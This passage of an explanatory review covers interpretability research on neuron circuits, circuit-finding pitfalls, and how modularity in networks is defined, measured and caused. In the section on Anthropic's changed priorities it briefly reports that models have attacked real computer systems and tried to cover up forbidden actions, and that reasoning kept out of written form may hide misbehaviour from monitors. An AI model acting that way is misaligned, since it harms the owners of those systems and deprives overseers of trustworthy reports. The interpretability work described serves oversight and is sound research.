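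This causal experiment has a sensible control and shows that the group matters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary, and whether other neurons would work just as well. Yavuz couldn't fit the 32-billion-parameter model into the available memory, so he or she used smaller models and new groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

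Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify "Simba" before it can identify "Scar". Yavuz then patched the 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three models, 32 answers to the original questions were correct and confident enough to test. Patching made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of these cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

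The whole group was rarely necessary. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, Yavuz found two subsets with no neurons in common that were each enough to change the preferred answer. Yavuz identified these pairs from the models' logits and did not check the text the models would generate. In the one case where generated text was checked, the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B, all four subsets tested contained the same two neurons.

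Separate subsets were much more common when the model was unsure. Yavuz measured confidence as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the first-step answer. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where this margin was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. This could happen even if the neurons do the same thing whether the margin is low or high. Suppose each of four neurons can lower the margin by 1.5. If the margin is 2, any two of them can change the answer, so the four can be split into two separate pairs. If the margin is 5, it takes all four, so the group looks unique. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test.

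The most worrying result comes from an easier task, in which Qwen3-0.6B chose which of two cities was a country's capital. Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero, which reduced the model's margin between the two cities by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for reworded questions and ten new ones. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that they help the model recall capitals.

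But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The activations hardly varied between questions. They typically differed from their average by 0.12, while their typical size was 2.53. Zeroing them removed a steady signal that the model relies on, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried anything specific to the question. The random control couldn't show this because it only tests whether the chosen neurons matter more than most. Patching in values from other questions tests whether the content of their activity matters.

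The neurons from the two-step questions were more specific. They had a large effect on the question Yavuz used to select them and little effect on others. But inserting their values from an unrelated two-step question still lowered the median margin by 85% to 92%, depending on the model, so part of the effect came from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba". Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so these results don't show that those neurons have the same weaknesses.

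### Different circuits for the same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can find different circuits under different conditions even when the model uses the same mechanism. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". The researchers kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens had been in the models' training data.

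One study ran the pruning algorithm ACDC on five Pythia models, three times for each of four token-frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different connections. These differences don't necessarily mean that the models handle rare tokens in a special way, because connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also helped with tokens from other bands. A core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits.

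The likely explanation is the OR gate problem on a larger scale. When several connections can do the same job, the algorithm keeps some and discards others, and small differences in the input can change which ones it keeps. Makou and colleagues call the result phantom specialization.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the tests could have detected one. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components, and the tests used on the Pythia models detected the difference. In the Pythia models, the tests could still have missed very small differences in accuracy or specialised features inside a component.

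Makou and colleagues also found a problem with how researchers often score circuits. If the algorithm selects only one of a head's 20 outgoing connections, for example, many studies still keep all 20 when they measure how well the circuit works. Including the unselected connections raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so some published circuits may be much less complete than their scores suggest.

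The circuits in these results differ but seem to perform the same computation, which is fairly reassuring for anyone trying to understand how a model copies text. But deleting one circuit may not remove a behaviour, because the model may have another way to produce it.

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. According to Yavuz's summary, they found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could fit several interpretations. A researcher could therefore identify the right components and still be wrong about the algorithm.

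### Localisation illusions

Intervening on a part of the network that it doesn't normally use can also produce exactly the expected effect. Suppose the input *x* is either 1 or −1. Unit A copies *x* but affects nothing else. Unit B is always 0. Unit C also copies *x*, and the output is C + 2B. Normally, *x* affects the output only through C.

Now suppose a researcher runs the network with *x* = 1 but patches in the value from *x* = −1 along the direction in which A and B increase together. The pair (A, B) is (1, 0) when *x* = 1 and (−1, 0) when *x* = −1, so the average of A and B falls from 0.5 to −0.5. The patch therefore subtracts 1 from both units, giving (0, −1). The output changes from 1 to 1 + 2·(−1) = −1, the same output the network produces when *x* = −1.

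The patch took information from A, which has no effect on the output, and used it to switch on B, which is normally inactive. This can make it seem that the researcher has found where the network stores *x*. Patching both units completely reveals the error, because it gives (−1, 0) and the output stays at 1. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the full set of units that contains it has none, the intervention has probably created a pathway instead of finding one.

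Researchers can make a similar mistake without any intervention. The classic example of superposition came from work by Cammarata and Chris Olah in 2019 on the image network InceptionV1, which spreads a car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. The connections were real, but the two researchers assumed the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover, without finding a later unit that did so. Cammarata now considers this a misreading, because no later unit uses that combination.

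Cammarata also attributes the confusing units in InceptionV1's last layer mostly to the network's design. In retrained versions with an improved design, 99% to 100% of that layer's units were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis. The argument weakens the best-known example of superposition, but superposition is still geometrically possible.

### Proofs about minimal circuits

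Researchers cannot always find the smallest working circuit, so the one they find may include unnecessary parts. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, which is too many to test. Adolfi and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm can find minimal circuits quickly in every possible network. The problem may be easier in trained networks, but researchers have no guarantee of this.

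They can settle for weaker kinds of minimality. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain four of them with a network that has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. It combines six components by XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The components are

*v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *v*₆ = 0.

Since *v*₂ cancels *v*₃ and *v*₄ cancels *v*₅, the output is always *x*₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs *x*₂ for every input.

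| Kind of minimality | What breaks the circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component | *v*₁ to *v*₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | Same, and no faithful circuit is smaller | *v*₁ |

In the circuit *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃, removing either *v*₂ or *v*₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves *v*₁, which gives the right answer by itself. Single ablations therefore make *v*₂ and *v*₃ look essential, even though the circuit works without both. This is the opposite of the error in the OR gate, where single ablations made useful parts look irrelevant.

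The last two circuits in the table share no components. One passes *x*₂ straight through, while the other combines *x*₁ with *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ so that *x*₁ cancels out. Both are faithful, so a researcher couldn't use even a proof of faithfulness to choose between the two explanations.

The weaker kinds take far fewer tests to find. For 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 10 tests, because the algorithm can repeatedly halve the range containing the point where the circuit breaks. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take about a million, because the algorithm may have to retest the remaining components after each removal.

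Hadad and colleagues also replace spot checks with proofs. Researchers usually compare a circuit with the full model on a sample of inputs, so the two may disagree on inputs that nobody tried. The new method runs a copy of the circuit alongside the full network on the same input. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that their outputs never differ by more than a set amount for any input within a certain distance of the examples. In a second kind of proof, the values that replace the missing components can be any that those components could produce across a range of inputs.

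In tests on vision networks commonly used in verification research, circuits found by sampling stopped matching the full network after even tiny changes to the input, while the new circuits came with a proof that their outputs would keep matching within a chosen range. This is a substantial improvement in reliability, though the tests did not include large language models. The proof also does not show what the circuits' components mean.

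### Five principles as a checklist

Most of these failures happen when a researcher draws a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. Hu and colleagues propose five principles to prevent this, along with a "Principle 0" about measurement that applies to all the others. They can be written as questions to ask about any circuit claim:

| Principle | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Measurement | Does the result depend on how it was measured? | Repeat it with another score or replacement value |
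| 1. Object | Is a neuron, feature or circuit the right thing to study? | Look for the computation at neighbouring levels |
| 2. Use | Does the system use the information found there? | Change the information and watch later stages |
| 3. Role | What operation does the component perform? | Predict which later quantities will change and which won't |
| 4. Organisation | How do the components depend on each other? | Disturb particular inputs or paths and measure the steps between |
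| 5. Invariance | What stays the same under other conditions? | Repeat across training runs, tasks and model sizes |

The claim about the neurons in Yavuz's capitals task fails at the start, because zeroing their activations and resampling them give opposite impressions. The claim that certain transistors are specific to Donkey Kong fails on the third principle.

For the first principle, Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex. Researchers could still decode task variables after excluding the neurons that were individually selective for them, so studying only selective neurons would have missed part of the code. For the fifth, they cite language-model studies in which the overall algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carried it out changed. Similarly, separate training runs of sparse autoencoders can find different features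 but roughly the same subspaces.

Hu and colleagues don't want researchers to treat the principles as "a static checklist". A result on the fifth principle may show that the stable pattern is more abstract than the original circuit, and the researcher then has to return to the first. A single study also doesn't have to cover every principle. The argument for the principles rests on past cases, but planted algorithms could be used to test directly whether researchers who follow the principles reach the right answer more often.

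### Anthropic's change of priorities

Much of this work aimed to explain fully how a model produces its behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed attribution graphs, had made this its main long-term goal. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had moved substantially away from this goal over the past year. The team now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, and work that describes models' thinking at different levels of abstraction.

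A complete account has proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives more urgent reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss signs of misbehaviour. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

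Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and other team members described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

These decisions are evidence of what the teams think is worth their time, but they don't show that particular circuits are wrong. A monitor can be useful without a complete or unique circuit, as long as its signal reliably predicts misbehaviour, including when the model or its task changes.

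Cammarata thinks the prospects for understanding networks directly are far better than many researchers had feared. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Goodfire counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activity separately and estimated that about 90% of these sides have one main function. If that estimate holds, individual neurons will be much easier to describe. Researchers will still have to find which combinations of neurons a behaviour needs, and the 12-neuron experiments suggest that these combinations can change with the model's confidence.

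## What does it mean for a network to be modular, and how is that measured?

Each circuit described so far carries out one behaviour, but a brain or a language model has many. Researchers can repair, edit or explain one behaviour separately from the rest if the system is modular, which means roughly that it divides into parts with separate jobs. But they use the word "modular" for several different properties, and a system can have one without the others.

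### Three ideas with one name

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made modules a central topic in psychology with his book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features of Fodor's modules, including speed, automatic operation and a characteristic pattern of breakdown. A module doesn't need all nine, but informational encapsulation is close to essential. An encapsulated system can use only its input and its own stored information.

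The standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines have arrowheads pointing in opposite directions. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer, so their visual system apparently can't use what they know. Fodor thought that perception and language are modular in this sense but that reasoning is not, because almost any belief can be relevant to almost any other. Critics doubt that even perception is fully encapsulated. For example, people shown one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes.

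Network scientists use "modular" to describe wiring. A network has structural modularity if its components form groups that are densely connected internally and sparsely connected to each other. Neuropsychologists, who study the effects of brain damage, are more interested in functional modularity, which means that different functions depend on separable parts, so damage can impair one function and spare another.

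A transformer shows why these ideas need separate names. Its layers share one residual stream, so the wiring gives every layer access to what earlier layers have written. But two of the model's functions could still depend on different parts of that stream.

Specialisation is another distinct property. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) describes typical modules as specialised, sparsely interacting and largely autonomous, but a component can be specialised without being autonomous. A car's battery has a specialised job, but the starter, the lights and the radio all depend on it. Components can also be separable without being specialised. In some of the mice described earlier, each half of the motor planning area could hold the plan for a movement without the other, but both held the same plan.

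Some psychologists prefer a looser definition. *Modularity in cognition* (2006) argues for defining modules by functional specialisation instead of encapsulation. This definition makes modules much easier to find, but finding one no longer shows that damage to it would leave other functions intact.

### Counting connections with Q

The usual measure of structural modularity is Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. Researchers first represent the network as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by links (edges), and divide the nodes into modules. Q is the share of edges that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance.

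The comparison with chance is necessary because a researcher who only minimised the edges between groups could succeed by putting every node in one group. Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks* that a good division has fewer edges between groups than expected.

Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write the measure as a sum over modules:

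Q = Σ [*l*/*L* − (*d*/2*L*)²].

Here *L* is the number of edges in the whole network, *l* is the number inside the module, and *d* is the number of edge ends attached to the module's nodes. Each edge has two ends, so the module has a fraction *d*/2*L* of all the ends. If the ends were joined at random, the chance that both ends of an edge belonged to the module would be about (*d*/2*L*)².

Take two triangles joined by one edge, which makes 7 edges and 14 ends. If each triangle is a module, it has 3 edges inside it and 7 ends, so its expected share is (7/14)² = 1/4. The total is

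Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36.

Treating the whole network as one module gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. Moving a triangle's node that touches the connecting edge into the other triangle's module leaves modules of two and four nodes and gives a Q of about 0.12. Researchers usually search for the division with the highest Q, which here puts each triangle in its own module.

According to *Fast algorithm for detecting community structure in networks*, modularity values above about 0.3 appear to indicate significant structure. But Fortunato and Barthélemy warn that random graphs can reach high values by chance, so a score means little until it is compared with the scores of random graphs of the same size.

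They also found that maximising Q can hide small modules in a large network. In their example, 30 groups of five nodes form a ring. The nodes within each group are all connected to one another, and a single edge joins each group to the next. Treating each group as a module gives a Q of 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups into 15 pairs raises Q to 0.888, so a program that maximises Q will miss the real groups. A researcher who finds a module this way has to check whether it contains smaller ones.

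### Why a trained network is more than a graph

Artificial networks raise a more basic problem, because researchers must decide what counts as an edge. A group that began work at the 2022 AI Safety Camp used Q for lack of a better measure, but argued that a trained network is not simply a weighted graph. Researchers can turn the weights into edge strengths in various ways, and the group found none clearly justified (posts collected in *Selection Theorems*, Callum McDougall, 2022).

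One objection is that connections can cancel. Suppose a unit in one module has activation *a* and connects with weight 1 to two units in another module. Those two units compute *b* + *a* and *c* + *a*, and a third unit in that module subtracts the second value from the first, which gives *b* − *c* whatever the value of *a*. A graph of the weights contains two strong connections between the modules, but the second module's result doesn't depend on the first module.

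A graph built only from weights also leaves out each unit's bias, a constant added to its inputs. If the bias is negative enough, the unit never becomes active, and its connections carry no signal.

Measuring modularity by correlations between units' activity, rather than by weights, creates a different error. Suppose a network counts the ducks in a picture and, by a separate calculation, counts the shadows. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts will rise and fall together in the training pictures. The two sets of units will look connected even though neither affects the other.

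The group therefore proposed an intervention in which researchers set the activations in one part of the network to values that don't match the current input, then measure how much information about those values reaches another part. In the duck example, changing the duck count would not affect the shadow count. When the group published the proposal, it had tried the idea only on a simple thought experiment about coin tosses. It had also begun to doubt whether modules should be groups of neurons, and was considering subspaces instead.

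### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists had long studied patients with brain damage to test whether functions are separable. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives a classic example from reading. One patient, KT, could read every regular word and made-up word in the test but only 47% of irregular words, such as "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint". Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones.

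KT's results alone could mean that irregular words are harder to read, so any damage affects them first. WB's results make this unlikely, because WB read many real words but failed on made-up words that KT could read. Together the two cases form a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, while damage to a different part does the reverse. Many researchers concluded that the brain has one module for stored words and another for the rules of pronunciation.

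The pattern can be misleading if both tasks depend on the same resource in different ways. Suppose that losing some of the resource lowers performance on task 1 steadily, while performance on task 2 holds up at first and then collapses:

| Patient | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, mild damage | 75% | 95% |
| B, severe damage | 25% | 5% |

Patient A does better on task 2 than on task 1, and patient B does better on task 1 than on task 2, even though there is only one resource. However, A outperforms B on both tasks. A double dissociation is more convincing when each patient also outperforms the other on one task, as KT and WB did.

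Even then, the damaged parts may not be modules for the two tasks. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that Plaut (1995) trained to map a word's spelling to its meaning. It had feed-forward connections, which pass signals onwards, and recurrent connections, which feed them back. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so the recurrent connections helped more with concrete words. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired performance on abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired performance on concrete words. The two sets of connections did different things, but neither was a store of abstract or concrete words.

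Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and explains them as the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a network at random many times and report only the most extreme results, the first task will be more impaired in some of those results and the second task in others.

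Bullinaria is more optimistic about the traditional inference. In Bullinaria's simulations of networks that spread their work over many units, damage generally produced dissociations in only one direction, with regular items surviving better than irregular ones, once chance effects in very small networks were excluded. But common irregular words can also survive better than rare regular ones, so an experimenter who doesn't control for word frequency can get a misleading double dissociation. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two functions depend on different things, but researchers need further tests to identify those things.

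Experimenters can rarely choose where to damage a human brain, so they often measure selectivity instead. They look for neurons, or small cubes of tissue in a brain scan, that respond more strongly during one function than another. Selectivity is only a proxy for double dissociation, because a neuron may respond during a function that doesn't depend on it. A lack of selectivity is also hard to interpret. Extensive brain-scan studies of the human language network have found no reliable separation between grammar and meaning at the level of single cubes of tissue, but the two could still be separable in a way that such measurements can't detect.

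### Modules that no single neuron shows

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that researchers have often treated two claims as one: that single neurons are not specialised, and that the network is not modular. Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Suppose neuron 1 has the activation *a* + *b* and neuron 2 has *a* − *b*. One function needs *a*, which the next layer recovers as half the sum of the neurons. The other needs *b*, which is half their difference. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 1, removing parts of this activity has the following effects:

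| What the experimenter removes | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Value recovered for *a* | Value recovered for *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| The *a* direction | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| The *b* direction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing either neuron damages both functions, so by the usual test the network has no modules. But in a plot with one axis for each neuron, changing *a* moves the activity along one diagonal and changing *b* moves it along the other. The diagonals are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees aligns one with *a* and the other with *b*. Removing the activity along each rotated axis in turn gives a perfect double dissociation.

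A rotation cannot always separate two variables. If neuron 1 has the activation *a* + *b* and neuron 2 has the activation *b*, then changing *a* affects only neuron 1, while changing *b* affects both neurons equally. The directions of these two changes are 45 degrees apart, and rotated axes stay perpendicular, so no rotation can align the axes with both. A more general linear map can separate the variables, because subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives *a*, and neuron 2 is already *b*.

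Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity that correspond to these cases. They multiply the list of activations, *h*, by a matrix *T* to get a new list:

*z* = *Th* = (*z*_A, *z*_B, *z*_rest).

(They call the matrix *Q*, but it has nothing to do with the graph measure.) The first block of numbers should serve function A, the second should serve function B, and the third keeps everything else. The levels differ in what *T* may do:

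| Level | What *T* may do | What a module is |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Reorder the neurons | A set of neurons |
| Orthogonal | Rotate the axes | A subspace perpendicular to the other modules |
| Linear | Also stretch and slant the axes, within a limit | A subspace that can lie at an angle to the others |

A network that is modular at one level in the table is also modular at every level above it, so a network with separate sets of neurons for two functions is modular at all three. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to find directions across many neurons, but they want individual features that people can interpret. Saha and colleagues instead look for whole subspaces that they can remove without damaging another function.

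### Removing a subspace from a recurrent network

Saha and colleagues first tested the idea on recurrent networks with 256 units. In one task, a network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a signal indicating which one to report. They used gradient descent to adjust *T* until a simple readout from one block could give the right answers about motion and one from the other block could do so for colour.

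This training shows only that each block contains enough information. To find out whether the network depends on it, the researchers ran the network on new trials. At every time step they multiplied the activations by *T*, set one block to zero, used the inverse of *T* to return to the original neurons, and let the network continue. Average accuracy across ten networks was:

| What the researchers removed | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
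|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion block | 51% | 84% |
| Colour block | 85% | 56% |
| Everything outside the two blocks | 72% | 72% |

They summarise such results in a double dissociation index, which is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. Here the smaller intended drop is 31.4 percentage points, for colour, and the larger unintended drop is 3.6, so the index is about 0.28. Its theoretical maximum is 1, but guessing gives 50% accuracy in this task, so a network that starts at 87% can hardly score above 0.37. The separation is therefore stronger than the index suggests. Reordering the neurons or rotating the axes gave scores near zero, so these networks were modular only at the linear level.

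An older method gave very different results. It finds the single direction that best predicts the motion evidence and another that best predicts the colour evidence. Both directions predicted the evidence fairly well (R² of about 0.77 and 0.76), but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network did not need that direction to make its decision.

The most striking results came from networks that had each learned 11 tasks. The researchers chose two tasks with no computation in common. In one, the network responds in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and in the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used the softplus function, a smooth version of the rule that replaces negative values with zero. Others used tanh, which squeezes each unit's activity into the range from −1 to 1. The indices were:

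| How the researchers chose the blocks | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Most selective units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for better groupings of the tanh units raised the unit-level score only to 0.08. Earlier researchers had concluded from the behaviour of single units that tanh networks lack modular structure. But these results show that the two tasks are separable, though only in subspaces that are not aligned with individual units.

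The tanh networks also show that specialised units are not enough to make a network modular. About 30% of their units counted as specialised for one task because their activity varied much more during that task than during the other. But removing the most selective units impaired performance on the other task so much that the index was zero.

### Content, style, grammar and meaning

Saha and colleagues next looked for separate subspaces in trained vision and language models. For vision, they repainted 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles. They trained *T* to place pictures with the same content close together in one block and pictures with the same style close together in the other.

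The test used 100 new photographs in 100 new styles, so every picture had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. The researchers found each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. In Swin-Base, a transformer that classifies images, neighbours in the style block included 16 times as many pictures of the same style as neighbours in the content block. Neighbours in the content block included 5 times as many pictures with the same content as neighbours in the style block. With a rotation, these ratios fell to 7.2 and 2.6. With only reordering of the neurons, they were close to 1, so the separation was not visible in single neurons. Most of the other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNets, an older family of image classifiers, showed almost no separation.

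For language, the researchers trained *T* on paraphrases and on sentences that share a grammatical pattern but not a meaning. In GPT-2 XL, the best match in the grammar block had the right pattern about 20 times as often as the best match in the meaning block. The meaning block did nearly five times as well as the grammar block at finding paraphrases. Reordering the neurons produced no separation.

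The grammar result needs some caution, because a block could also find sentences with the same pattern by detecting small words they share. Two of the published examples, "Humans sweat through pores on their skin when exercising" and "Artists paint through brushes in their hands when creating", share "through", "their" and "when". Across the test set, however, sentences with the same pattern had few words in common at the same positions.

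A larger limitation is that these retrieval tests, like the decoders described earlier, measure what each block contains and not what the model uses. Saha and colleagues describe content and style, and grammar and meaning, as dissociating under ablation, but they removed subspaces and measured the effect on behaviour only in the recurrent networks. They acknowledge that the next step is to remove the content block from a vision model and check whether the model can still judge textures but no longer recognise objects. For now, the evidence for functional modularity is much stronger for the recurrent networks than for the vision and language models.

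### Can a trained map invent modules?

A flexible enough map might separate two functions even if the network does not, so Saha and colleagues tested for this in several ways. For each map learned on the motion and colour task, they generated 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. The random maps had an average index of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned ones. Maps trained with shuffled answers reached only 0.01. In the vision model, training with shuffled labels for content and style also produced almost no separation.

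The method also failed to separate functions that should not be separable. In the networks with 11 tasks, the researchers tried to separate the comparison of two stimuli from the same comparison with a delay, which requires the first task's computation plus memory. Even the best setting gave an index of only 0.05. They also could not separate the content of pictures of handwritten digits from the category of digit, because anyone who knows exactly what is in the picture also knows which digit it is.

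These controls make it unlikely that the modules are just products of a flexible method. They don't show that the modules are unique, since a different map might divide the same activity equally well. Removing everything outside the motion and colour blocks lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points, so the blocks don't contain everything the tasks need.

The rise in scores from one level to the next is also partly a result of the search method. The researchers started each search for a rotation from a division by units, started each search for a linear map from a rotation, and kept the best version they found, so a looser level was unlikely to score much worse than a stricter one. The size of the rise is more informative, and it was large in the tanh networks.

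Researchers also have to name the two functions in advance and supply examples of each. They can use the method to test a proposed division, but not to find out how many modules a network has or what those modules do.

### Subspaces and the brain

Saha and colleagues used the learned blocks to predict brain activity in scans of four people looking at the same 1,000 photographs. The style block was better at predicting activity in the early visual areas V1 and V2, while the content block was better for later areas involved in recognising objects. This fits the accepted view that early areas respond to local details such as texture and later ones to what the picture shows.

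The study also used scans of five people reading 627 sentences. It identified each person's language areas with a localizer, a contrast between two conditions that picks out the areas responding to one function. The conditions here were words and made-up words. The meaning block predicted activity in these areas better than the grammar block, but the model's original activations, which contain both, predicted it best.

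Meaning blocks from captions predicted activity in the visual cortex better than grammar blocks did. The researchers also generated pictures from the sentences, and the content blocks for those pictures predicted activity in the language areas almost as well as the original sentence activations did.

These comparisons help identify which part of a model's activity resembles the brain's. But they are correlations, and the researchers applied *T* to the models, not to the brain recordings. The results therefore don't show that grammar and meaning occupy separate subspaces in the brain.

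If the same cells carry two functions in different directions, studies of brain damage might never detect the separation. A stroke that destroyed those cells would impair both functions, as removing either neuron did in the example with *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Finding no double dissociation in patients would then be evidence against separate groups of cells but not against separate subspaces. In an artificial network, researchers can test for both, because they can remove a direction and leave every neuron in place.

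## What makes a network modular, and does it help understanding?

Ordinary training rewards a network for right answers, whether or not its parts have separate jobs. Far more arrangements of weights give the right answers without modules than with them, so the modules that do appear need an explanation. Researchers have proposed several causes and tested most of them by changing one condition of training or simulated evolution and checking whether modules form.

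### Goals that keep changing

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that organisms become modular because their environments change one part at a time. A colder climate, for example, requires a different way of regulating temperature but not different legs. Suppose a modular network has 100 weights and a new goal affects only one module of ten weights. The network can adapt by changing those ten, while a non-modular network of the same size may have to change almost all 100.

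Kashtan and Alon tested this on a simulated retina four pixels wide and two high. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which copies the more successful networks with random changes. When the goal was always to detect patterns on both the left and the right, the evolved networks were not modular. When the goal kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks split into one module for each side, plus a small final part that combined their results. Only that final part had to change when the goal switched.

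The 2022 AI Safety Camp group that criticized the measure Q also tried to repeat the retina experiment and mostly failed. Its networks stayed non-modular whether or not the goal changed, across many mutation rates, population sizes and ways of choosing parents. The group did not copy the original selection procedure exactly, and it did not attempt a second experiment from 2005 that used logic circuits. Still, if the effect is supposed to explain modularity throughout biology, it should appear even when the procedure is slightly different.

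The group suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals may favour a tangled network that is good at that switch. If so, researchers could draw each new goal at random from a large set with shared subtasks and never repeat one. Another possibility was that the group's algorithm could not find modular solutions. The group had not settled the question when it reported the failure. Its later posts, which Callum McDougall collected, include one on how to define modularity and a list of ten experiments for others to run.

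### Connections that cost something

Clune, Mouret and Lipson used almost the same retina task in 2013 but kept the goal fixed and favoured networks with fewer connections. These networks formed the left and right modules that Kashtan and Alon had described, while networks evolved without this pressure were tangled. When the researchers then changed the goal once, from "and" to "or", the modular networks adapted faster. They concluded that modularity first evolves because selection favours fewer connections, and then also helps networks adapt to changing goals. Combining selection for fewer connections with changing goals made the networks even more modular.

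This explanation suits brains, where every connection takes up space and uses energy. It works less well for modules in bacteria, whose signalling molecules don't need wires.

In a brain, a long connection also takes more material and energy than a short one. Jacobs and Jordan showed in 1992 that a bias towards short connections can lead a network to learn a modular architecture. In 2023, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues extended the idea by training recurrent networks whose units had fixed positions in a three-dimensional box. The networks had to remember where a goal was and then choose a step towards it. Training penalised connections according to their length and to how easily signals could pass between the two units through the network as a whole. These networks became more modular than networks with an ordinary penalty on weights. Units with related functions also ended up near each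 other, and many units showed mixed selectivity. Because this one constraint reproduced several features of real brains, it is a more convincing explanation than one that produces only modules.

### Many tasks and few weights

A network that has to perform many tasks may develop specialized groups of units even without a penalty on its connections. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals, such as remembering a location or comparing two stimuli. Groups of units formed that were active mainly in related tasks, and silencing a group impaired mainly those tasks. Networks with tanh units showed no such groups, so the result depended on the activation function.

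Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained a network on five tasks while penalising the absolute size of its weights. The network had three hidden layers of 300 units. It received two binary numbers, *a* and *b*, and had to compute *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*), each at its own set of outputs.

This kind of penalty (L1) tends to push unneeded weights to zero, because its pull doesn't weaken as the weight shrinks. The more common L2 penalty uses the square of the weight, so its pull is 100 times weaker at a weight of 0.01 than at 1, and it shrinks weights without eliminating them.

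Shi and colleagues measured specialisation by estimating how much each weight affected each of the five calculations. Their score is higher when each important weight matters mainly to one calculation. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score after training was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong penalty. The first layer changed much less, which makes sense if all five calculations need similar early processing. An L2 penalty of the same strength produced less specialisation in the deeper layers.

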